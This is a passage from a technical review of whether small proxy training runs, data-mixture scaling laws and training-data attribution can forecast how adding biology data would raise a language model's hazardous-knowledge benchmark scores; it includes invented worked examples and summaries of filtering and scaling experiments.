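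Real papers wouldn't produce such a clean jump, because some virology facts appear in hundreds of documents and others in only one, so the model size needed to learn them varies. For this reason, Gu and colleagues expect transitions to be less visible in varied data, though they still expect them for individual facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the same pattern in existing models. Each model doesn't memorise facts that appear below a certain frequency, and overall accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. A WMDP score could likewise rise smoothly with model size. A proxy might then show a small gain from the most common facts, and the developer would underestimate how many rarer ones the target would learn.

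### Protein models with and without viruses

The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators measured how the effect of training data changes with model size in protein language models, which biologists use. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins, which made up only 0.9% of the training sequences. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

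They measured each model's loss on viral proteins that neither model had trained on. They also used Spearman's rank correlation to test how well each model ranked mutations in viral proteins by their measured effects in the laboratory.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss from filtering | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
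| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On the mutation test, the changes were statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes. A developer who ran proxies with up to 150 million parameters would have found no clear sign that viral data mattered for this task. Loss showed an effect at every size, so it would have been a better warning. It gave an early signal here but not in Gu and colleagues' experiments, possibly because viral proteins share patterns that even a small model can partly learn, while random biographical facts share none.

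The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any size. At 650 million parameters, the gap on viral mutations nearly tripled between training steps 25,000 and 150,000, so a short run would also have understated the effect.

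Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. This is close to the forecaster's problem of predicting the effect of adding data. After the same number of training steps, larger models had improved more. The largest matched its unfiltered counterpart after less than $80 of computing time.

The trend relies heavily on retroviruses, which accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss at 3 billion parameters and were the only family of viruses for which the mutation results clearly got worse. The team trained one model for each combination of size and filter, and notes that no benchmark yet connects these scores to biological risk.

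*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports a similar trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, again with 1% dual-use text. As the models grew, the difference in loss between those trained on filtered and unfiltered data widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. The paper suggests that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can get from other text, while large models depend more on the subject's own text to improve further.

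### What a 7,000-fold setback means

The largest reported effect comes from filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A medical sentence in a travel article can teach a model some medicine, but removing the whole article would also discard its non-medical text.

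To label tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on a sample and used that instead.

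They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. One leaves a token in the text but ignores the model's error in predicting it, so the model isn't trained to produce it. The other also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context either. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could raise the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, while raising the loss on biology less.

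Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The largest model trained with placeholders had used about 7,000 times that much compute, and the largest trained with document filtering had used about 30 times as much. Both ratios grew with model size.

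The factor of 7,000 compares the training compute that filtered and unfiltered models need to reach the same poor performance at predicting medical text. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered one would have matched it in about an hour on the same hardware. The factor doesn't measure the compute needed to teach the filtered model medicine, since someone could simply train it on medical text. The exact number is less certain than the trend. If training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, the largest run used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the researchers would have had to extend the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest one to get a factor of 7,000.

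On multiple-choice medical exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance. Rathi and Radford also tested smaller models on these exams, but even the unfiltered ones scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect. A developer using those smaller models as proxies could not have detected an effect either.

In these results, filters worked better as models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that a filter misses. The threshold formula suggests how this could happen. A filter that catches 95% of the relevant text leaves one twentieth of it. With an exponent of 1.152, a model about 13 times larger has a critical share 20 times lower, so it could learn from the remaining text what the smaller model could barely learn from the full amount.

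### When size reverses a ranking

Model size can also change which of two datasets is better. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics solutions written by stronger models. For each problem, they chose either the solution to which the model being trained assigned the highest probability or the one to which it assigned the lowest. After five passes through the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the probable solutions on nine of ten tests and tied on the tenth. The 8-billion-parameter model did better with the improbable solutions on nine of ten. After one pass, the probable solutions gave better results on most tests at every model size.

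A developer who ran a small or short trial would have picked the wrong dataset for the largest model. But the study used fine-tuning, and its models differed in generation as well as size, with one specialised in mathematics. It is therefore weaker evidence than the pretraining experiments about the effect of adding virology papers.

### Can small runs reveal the threshold?

Gu and colleagues argue that the threshold share is predictable because it follows a power law in model size. Testing a small model at the planned share of virology can't locate the threshold, because the model scores zero whether it is just below the threshold or far below it. The developer would have to train small models of several sizes on much larger shares than planned, find the share at which each size starts to learn, and extrapolate to the size of the target model.

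This could take relatively little compute. Testing five shares at each of three model sizes (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) would take 15 runs. If each run used 32 billion tokens, together they would need about 7% of the compute required to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. The developer would also need to choose shares on both sides of each threshold, which might take several attempts.

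The main test of the power law outside artificial data used questions about Wikipedia subjects. Gu and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and measured the popularity below which each existing model's answers became unreliable. In three model families, this cutoff generally fell as a power law of model size, though the slopes differed. A line fitted to 30 models closely predicted the cutoffs for a separate family, OLMo.

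The fit is still loose for individual models. When the team used it in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Very small proxies may not follow the fit. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which fits a related formula for factual recall, suggests that one of its assumptions fails below a certain size, where models produce formulaic inventions instead of imperfect memories.

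To forecast a WMDP score from even an accurate threshold, the developer would have to estimate how often each tested fact appears in the mixture, counting paraphrases and text already in the mixture, and then work out which facts the target model would learn. None of these studies did this for hazardous knowledge. They studied biographies, general facts, medicine and proteins, or measured only loss on dual-use text.

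The evidence on continued pretraining is limited to small models. Gu and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter checkpoint on 64 billion tokens, of which 20% were biographies. The model recalled 0.4% of the facts, the same as guessing, when there were 2.56 million biographies, and 33% when there were half as many. So continued pretraining seems to have a threshold too, but they didn't measure how it changes with model size.

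Trial branches from the developer's own checkpoint avoid the difference in size, but they can be too short. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on training from scratch, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose faster than exponentially as the share fell towards the threshold. A branch could therefore show no sign of facts that the model would learn in the full run.

Very large models are the least tested. Gu and colleagues found transitions at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained those models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens. The theory describes fully trained models, so these thresholds may reflect too little training instead of competition for capacity. Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion parameters, is more than 1,200 times the size of the largest model they trained from scratch at length. If a small proxy shows no change at the planned share, that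 is almost no evidence that the data is safe to add to a model as large as Beam.

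## Can scaling laws for data mixtures predict a hazardous score?

A pair of proxy runs compares two mixtures at one model size. A developer who trains on many mixtures at several sizes can fit a data-mixture scaling law to the results and use it to predict the outcome for an untried mixture and size. Predicting a test score this way usually takes two formulas, one that predicts loss from the mixture and another that predicts the score from loss. The first works fairly well on ordinary text, but the second is much less reliable, and adding data can make it inaccurate.

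### From mixture shares to loss

Ordinary scaling laws ignore the mixture. The standard one, known as the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find E and the other constants by fitting the formula to training runs.

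Ye and colleagues added the mixture in 2024. Their formula, as *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* writes it, covers one model size and one length of training at a time:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ hⱼ)

Lᵢ is the loss on text of type i, and hⱼ is the share of training tokens from source j. The constant cᵢ is a floor, and kᵢ scales the part of the loss above it. Each tᵢⱼ describes how strongly source j affects the loss on type i, and negative values lower it. The sum covers every source, so the formula for loss on virology papers also includes the effects of web text and code.

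Suppose the invented developer measures loss on virology papers. Without the new biology data, the model would finish with a loss of 2.13, and the floor is 1.80. If t is −1.5 for the biology data and zero for the text it replaces, a 10% share multiplies the remaining 0.33 by exp(−0.15), or 0.86, and the loss falls to 2.084. A 20% share would lower it to 2.044. The first ten percentage points reduce the loss by 0.046 and the next ten by 0.040, because the formula assumes diminishing returns.

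Ye and colleagues extrapolated to larger models separately, using an ordinary scaling law. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put mixture, size and data into a single formula. Their additive law is

L = E + 1/(Σᵢ Cᵢ hᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on any text the developer chooses, and hᵢ is again the share of source i. Cᵢ measures how useful that source is for predicting the chosen text, and γᵢ controls how quickly its returns diminish. The last two terms are the same as in the Chinchilla law.

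Under the additive law, switching from one mixture to another changes the loss by the same amount at every model size. The protein experiments of Maiwald and colleagues contradict this, because removing viral sequences raised the loss on viral proteins much more in large models than in small ones. The joint law of Shukor and colleagues allows for such differences by making A and B depend on the mixture:

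A_h = (Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ)^p and B_h = (Σᵢ bᵢ hᵢ)^q

The extra constants aᵢ, bᵢ, p and q also come from fitting. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven sources. They then predicted the loss of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mixtures left out of the fit. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the actual loss:

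| Text on which they measured loss | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub (code) | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The errors are small for general web pages and larger for scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, which are more relevant to a virology forecast. Even small errors can matter, because changing a mixture also has a small effect on the loss. In the invented example, the biology data lowers the loss by about 2%, so an error of 1.3% would be more than half the size of the effect. If the law made the same error for both mixtures, it would cancel when the developer subtracted one prediction from the other, but the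 published figures are for single losses and don't show how much cancels.

The fit used about four times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run it was meant to predict, although Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough. They gave every source at least a 10% share in the mixtures used for the fit, which is a more serious limit for safety forecasts. The comparison run without the biology data has a biology share of zero, where both laws can bend sharply, and no run shows by how much. Shukor and colleagues also assumed that sources never run out, and they didn't study continued pretraining.

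Extrapolating over a large range of model sizes adds more error. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to several different samples, each containing 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their values for E varied widely, so their predictions diverged for much larger models.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, worked in a setting closer to the invented one. They pretrained models of several sizes, then trained each for another 20 billion tokens on one of 11 mixtures of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text such as textbooks. They call their law CAMEL:

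L = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (wᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ)

M is the model's size, and wᵢ is the weight of topic i in the mixture. The topics are hidden components inferred during fitting, and one training source can contribute to several of them. CAMEL predicted a larger model's loss more accurately than the earlier laws did.

The derivation assumes that topic weights change only mildly, as they did in the experiments. The team raised or lowered one source at a time by a fifth of its share, so a source with 10% would go to 12% or 8%. Adding a subject that was nearly absent is a much bigger change, and the formula gives an infinite loss for a topic with zero weight. Each term also shrinks as the model grows, and so does the effect of changing a topic's weight. A single term of this form therefore can't describe the effect of viral proteins, which grew with model size.

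*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* criticises purely fitted formulas as black boxes that may not carry over to other datasets or larger scales. It instead derives a law from the assumptions that subjects compete for a model's limited capacity and that harder skills need more examples. This law has fewer constants and fitted the observed losses more closely. But all of these laws were fitted to gradual changes in average loss. If learning jumps at a threshold, as Gu and colleagues found, a law fitted only to results from below that threshold would not predict the jump.

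### Small collections and repeated text

Specialist collections are often small, so a developer may have to repeat them to reach their planned share of the training data. Shukor and colleagues' laws treat repeated text as if it were new. Sedova, Seto and colleagues correct for this in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They trained over 2,000 models, with 101 to 805 million parameters, on abundant general text mixed with a limited amount of German, mathematics, scientific papers or other specialist text.

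If a share h of the D_total training tokens comes from a collection of D_target unique tokens, the model passes over the collection r = h·D_total/D_target times. The law converts these passes into an equivalent amount of new text:

D_T = D_target · (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The fitted constant r₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Detailed virology makes up 1% of the invented developer's 200 billion tokens, or two billion. Suppose r₁ is 10. If the virology collection has 400 million unique tokens, the model passes over it five times, and the two billion tokens are worth 1.72 billion new ones. If it has only 100 million, the model passes over it 20 times, and the two billion tokens are worth 0.95 billion new ones.

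The predicted loss on the special text is then

L = E + C/N^β + B·N^δ/D_eff^α + γh, where D_eff = (1 − h)·D_total + τ·D_T

D_eff is the total effective data, and τ is the value of a token of special text relative to a token of general text. The factor N^δ makes a shortage of data more harmful to larger models. In the experiments, larger models overfitted after fewer passes but still reached lower losses. The term γh is a small penalty for giving the special text a large share.

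Earlier work on training with a single repeated dataset found that repeated text was worth nearly as much as new text for up to about four passes, with smaller but meaningful gains up to about 16. In mixtures, Sedova and colleagues found that repeating the special text 15 to 20 times could give the lowest loss on it, because the model kept seeing new general text. A small collection of hazardous papers could therefore have more influence than its size suggests.

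They measured the law's accuracy with R², the share of the variation in results that a formula accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average. They gave more weight to runs with a lot of repetition. At a fixed model size, they fitted the law to the first half of training, and it predicted the second half with an R² of 0.95 for German, 0.88 for mathematics and 0.80 for a mix of scientific papers and Wikipedia. When they predicted the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones, R² fell to 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics. A law that ignored repetition predicted the largest model almost as well, with 0.59 and 0.71.

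These losses are for text the model hasn't trained on. When repetition starts to raise this loss, the model may still be memorising the repeated papers. WMDP questions are often about facts from particular papers, so the model's WMDP score could keep rising after the predicted loss stops improving.

### From loss to accuracy

A scaling law can predict loss correctly without predicting test scores. Shukor and colleagues used their additive law to choose a mixture that would minimise loss on a small dataset of high-quality text, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. The model scored 37% on MMLU, while a model trained on the usual mixture scored 25%, which is chance. On ARC Easy, the school science test, both models scored 70%. The law helped them find a better mixture, but it didn't predict that the MMLU score would rise by 12 points while the ARC Easy score stayed the same.

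For the second step, Li, Gu and Zhang use an S-shaped curve, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. With a single loss L, the curve is

accuracy = C + A/(1 + exp(kL + B))

C is the accuracy from guessing, A is the distance from there to the highest possible score, k is the steepness of the curve, and B sets where its middle falls. When the loss is high, the model is guessing, and small reductions in loss hardly change its accuracy. They raise accuracy a lot in the middle of the curve, but only a little near the top, where the score is already close to its maximum.

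Suppose the curve for the invented virology test runs from 25% to 95%, with its midpoint at a loss of 2.00 and a steepness of 10. The table shows how much the score would rise if the loss were 0.02 lower.

| Loss | Accuracy | Rise if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 25.5% | 0.1 points |
| 2.13 | 40.0% | 2.5 points |
| 2.00 | 60.0% | 3.5 points |
| 1.60 | 93.7% | 0.2 points |

An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss barely changes the score near chance, but changes it by 3.5 percentage points in the middle of the range. The developer's predicted loss of 2.084 gives a score of 46%, below the 50% threshold. The score reaches 50% at a loss of 2.059, so the model would reach the threshold if its actual loss were 0.025, or 1.2%, lower than predicted. That difference is slightly less than the average error in the tests by Shukor and colleagues.

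The same curve can make the effect of new data hard to detect in a small model. If the data lowers the loss by 0.10 in both a small model and a larger one, the small model, starting at 2.50, gains 0.8 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. The larger model, starting at 2.13, gains nearly 15. A forecaster who applied the small model's score change to the larger model would underestimate the gain.

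Li and colleagues replaced the single loss with a weighted combination of losses on more than 200 sets of text, because a test such as MMLU draws on many kinds of knowledge. For each of 14 benchmarks, they fitted a curve to 80 checkpoints and predicted the scores of another 20 with low error. With over 200 weights and only 80 checkpoints, many combinations of weights could fit the data equally well. The 20 checkpoints also came from the same collection as the other 80, so their scores were easier to predict than those of a model trained on a new kind of data.

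They then used both formulas to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for any one token. The model's weighted average over seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 51.9% for a model whose mixture was chosen with the law of Ye and colleagues. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the first model scored 45.1% and the second 35.3%. Part of that gap may be chance because the test is so small. Still, mixtures with similar average scores can differ a lot in one capability, which matters because safety forecasts are about single capabilities.

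### Which kinds of text move which tests?

Ideally, a developer would have a table showing how much each kind of training text affects the score on each test. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) have come closest to producing one, in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*. They took 52 existing open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, sorted each model's training data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedia, legal, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web), and compared the models' results on 11 benchmarks.

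Their law adds a factor for each domain to the data term of the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) · Πₖ (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ)

The share of domain k is uₖ, so uₖD is the number of tokens from it. The symbol Π means the factors for all domains are multiplied together. Each benchmark has its own set of γ values. Text from a domain lowers the benchmark's loss faster than an average token would if the domain's γ is positive, and more slowly if it is negative.

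The domain shares improved predictions most on programming tests. For models left out of the fit, model size and total tokens alone gave an R² of 0.41 on HumanEval, and adding the domain shares raised it to 0.92. On MBPP, another programming test, R² rose from 0.20 to 0.88.

Mathematics text had the strongest association with programming scores. Its γ was 1.34 on HumanEval and 1.44 on MBPP, compared with 0.47 and 0.59 for code itself. Books and encyclopedia text had negative values on both tests. In a second version of the law, which included a term for pairs of domains, the largest benefits were where code appeared together with science or mathematics. Adding ordinary mathematics text could therefore raise a model's programming ability, and perhaps its hacking ability, even though the text contains nothing a hazard classifier would flag.

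Hamidieh and colleagues warn that these values are associations and don't by themselves establish cause and effect. The evidence is strongest for code and mathematics, because 30 of the models come from DataDecide, which includes models trained with code removed from the data and models trained with both code and mathematics removed. When the team fitted each mixture separately, they found that removing code lowered the data exponent β on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. Without code, doubling the training data cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 12% instead of 27%.

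They also trained new models on the mixtures that the law predicted to be best and worst for three tests, and on a balanced mixture. The results are in bits per byte, a unit of loss, so lower is better:

| Test | Parameters | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
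| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one every time, but the balanced mixture didn't always fall between them. It was better than the "best" mixture on IFEval at the smaller size and worse than the "worst" one on GSM8K at the larger size. The law seems to predict correctly which of two very different mixtures will do better, but it is less reliable for smaller changes.

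More than half of the models solved no HumanEval problems, so the team measured each model's loss, or how poorly it predicted a reference solution, and converted the results to a scale based on the models' ranks. The R² of 0.92 is for this scale, not the share of problems solved. Across the models, the correlation between loss and the share of problems solved was −0.54 on HumanEval and −0.39 on MBPP, where −1 would be a perfect match. A developer also can't tell from a rank whether a score will pass 50%.

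None of the 11 benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge, and "science" is a single domain, so a virology paper counts the same as an astronomy paper. The effect of science text is also hard to separate from that of other text, because the 52 models' training mixtures differed essentially only in their amount of code and their amount of books, science and legal text, which tended to rise and fall together. No model had only its science text removed.

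Reading γ as cause and effect can mislead. The γ of science text on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, was −0.54, which would mean that science papers are a poor way to prepare a model for science questions. But the models with the most science text were mainly two older families trained on the same corpus, so the value may reflect other differences between those families and the rest. When the team repeated the fit using only models with at least one billion parameters, γ shrank to −0.18.

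Anyone could run the WMDP questions on these 52 models and estimate a γ for each domain. The method can also use narrower categories than "science", such as virology, but someone would have to work out how much virology was in each model's training data. Without models that differ in the amount of virology they were trained on and in little else, the virology estimate would have the same problem as the science estimate.

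### When the data changes, the curve moves

The loss-to-accuracy step assumes that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities. That assumption has good support as long as the models were trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to test questions. For models trained on one corpus, the points fell along a single curve:

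L_test = K·(L_general − E_general)^κ + E_test

The two E values are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the model's size or learning rate barely moved the curve, and replacing the transformer, the design behind most language models, with a very different design called Mamba also had little effect. Changing the training corpus shifted the curve substantially, and removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it slightly.

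Adding data changes the corpus, so a curve fitted to earlier checkpoints may no longer apply. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues limited their 2026 method to changes in the model. In the invented case, the developer might fit a curve to its existing checkpoints, all trained without the new biology data, and use it to convert the predicted loss into a WMDP score. If the new data improves virology answers more than the change in general loss would suggest, the forecast will be too low.

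Measuring loss on virology papers instead of general text should help but may not fully solve the problem. Loss on papers falls partly because the model learns their headings and citation style, so the score could rise by less than the curve predicts. Plainly written summaries might have the opposite effect, teaching the model many of the tested facts while hardly lowering its loss on the papers.

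The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama looked better when they plotted scores on CoQA, a reading test, against loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they used loss on computer code. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of methods for choosing mixtures, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) list poor transfer between domains, models and validation sets among the field's main problems.

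### Only 39% of tests scaled predictably

Many scores are hard to predict from loss even when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of scaling and checked whether accuracy followed a simple curve as loss fell. It did on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly improved.

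The 39% figure depends on what counts as predictable. The researchers looked for a trend that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and counted sudden improvements as failures because an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Someone with data from the steep part might predict scores on a few of these tests well, but a developer whose small models still score near chance on virology only has data from the flat part.

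Some failures came from the experiments, not the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one group's results but improved steadily in another's. The two groups had used several of the same corpora but differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, the reading test, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it did show a trend in a set with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques could make such laws more reliable.

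Better measurement seems to improve prediction. When Hamidieh and colleagues used model size and total data to predict the share of HumanEval problems solved, the predictions were worse than simply guessing the average, with an R² of −0.11. Predicting loss on the reference solutions instead raised R² to 0.41. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), from researchers at Apple, predicts accuracy directly, without first predicting loss. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law as models grow, provided the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. Lourie and colleagues showed in 2026 that careful tuning of training settings also helps, though the improvement was in predicting loss.

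These replies make it more plausible that a developer scaling up a given recipe could predict how a score will rise. They help less with a data addition, which changes the recipe itself. Scaling laws may not even be worth fitting if the developer only wants to choose between corpora, since Magnusson and colleagues found in DataDecide that they did no better than ranking the corpora at a single small model size.

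The hypothetical developer can check whether the curve relating loss to WMDP score has moved. Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against loss on a few tests to see whether all the models fall on one line, which takes far less compute than training. The developer could record the loss on virology papers and the WMDP score at several checkpoints in its trial branches, both with and without the added biology data. If both sets of points lie on the same curve, it has some reason to use that curve for the full run. Otherwise, it should fit the curve only to branches that include the biology data, and allow for the curve moving again as training continues.

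## Can tracing behaviour back to training data identify risky additions?

Training-data attribution estimates the effect of single documents or tokens, whereas a scaling law describes a data addition by its share of the mixture and so counts every paper from the same source equally. With accurate estimates, the hypothetical developer could pick out the biology papers most likely to raise its model's virology score, including ones that no hazard classifier would flag. Researchers have obtained accurate estimates for small changes to short training runs. But nearly all of these estimates are for data the model has already trained on, and the developer needs them for data it hasn't yet added.

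### The effect of one document

Suppose f is a model's average loss on the correct answers to a set of virology questions. Let θ̂ be its parameters after training, and θ̂₋z its parameters after the same training without document z. The effect of removing z is

f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂)

If this is positive, the model predicts the answers worse without the document, so the document helped.

Measuring one document's effect on a model exactly requires a second training run that differs from the first only in that document. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports such a measurement in pretraining. The two runs were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one received a 194-token passage in a single row of a 256-row batch. By the final step, the effect of the passage had decayed. Each comparison needs a full training run, and a corpus has billions of examples, so researchers usually estimate the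 effects instead.

### Four kinds of estimate

Influence functions start with a much smaller change than removal, which is to give document z slightly less weight in training. Researchers calculate how f would respond and assume that full removal has a proportionally larger effect. In the notation of Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, the estimate is

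f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

N is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) of the document's loss shows which way the document pulls the parameters. H is the curvature of the training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data resists changes to the parameters. Multiplying ∇ℓ(z) by the inverse of H gives the shift in the parameters, and the gradient ∇f converts that shift into a change in the virology loss.

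For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models.

Gradient similarity leaves out H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. One training step on z with learning rate η lowers f by about η ∇f · ∇ℓ(z). In a toy model with two parameters, let ∇f be (2, −1). A document with gradient (1, 0.5) scores 1.5, so one step on it at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers f by about 0.015. A document with gradient (−0.5, 1) scores −2, so the same size of step raises f by about 0.02. Neither document has to be in the model's existing training data, so the developer could score its new biology papers before adding them.

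Regression replaces the calculus with many training runs. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe the approach, known as datamodelling. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, record each model's result, and fit a formula that predicts the result from the subset:

f ≈ b₀ + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset contains document i and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the estimated effect of including that document. The developer always has far more documents than it can do training runs, so the method is more practical for groups of documents. For example, the developer could split its biology documents into ten subjects and give each trial branch a random half of the subjects.

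*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method that differentiates through the training run itself. The method saves the state of training as the run proceeds, then works backwards one step at a time from the gradient of f at the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the weight of each document in the batch would have altered the next state, and therefore f. Adding up these effects over all the steps gives the exact rate at which f changes with each document's weight. The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as the training run and must be repeated for each quantity the researcher wants to trace.

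These methods can disagree even when each is computed perfectly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that they answer different questions:

| Method | Change to the data | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | More weight on one document | A single step |
| Influence function | Slightly more weight on one document | The model settles at a new minimum |
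| MAGIC | Slightly more or less weight on one document | The same run, step by step |
| Exact removal | One document left out | A complete new run |

One test used a simple image classifier for which the answers could be computed accurately. Ranking training examples by the effect of one training step gave almost unrelated results to ranking them by the effect of letting the model settle at a new minimum of the loss. Rankings also differed between removing an example and giving it more weight. A developer therefore has to choose the method that matches its planned change, and none of the four methods is designed for adding 20 billion tokens.

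### Checking the estimates by retraining

The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers choose a random group of documents, commonly 1% of the data, and add up their scores to predict how much the loss would change without them. They then retrain without the group and measure the actual change. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across many groups.

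Here is an invented example with four groups:

| Group left out | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Only B and C are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8, but the predictions are around ten times too small. A method with a high LDS can rank small removals by their effect, which is useful for choosing documents to inspect, but it may still get the size of the effect wrong.

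### Accurate for 100 steps, near chance for a full run

By this measure, MAGIC predicted much better than older methods when it appeared. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by dropping random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. Its predicted losses were also about the right size, unlike those of the older methods. Its accuracy fell as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the original dataset, while the real relationship is curved.

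Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC's calculation using a few checkpoints, had 0.39, and EK-FAC had 0.26.

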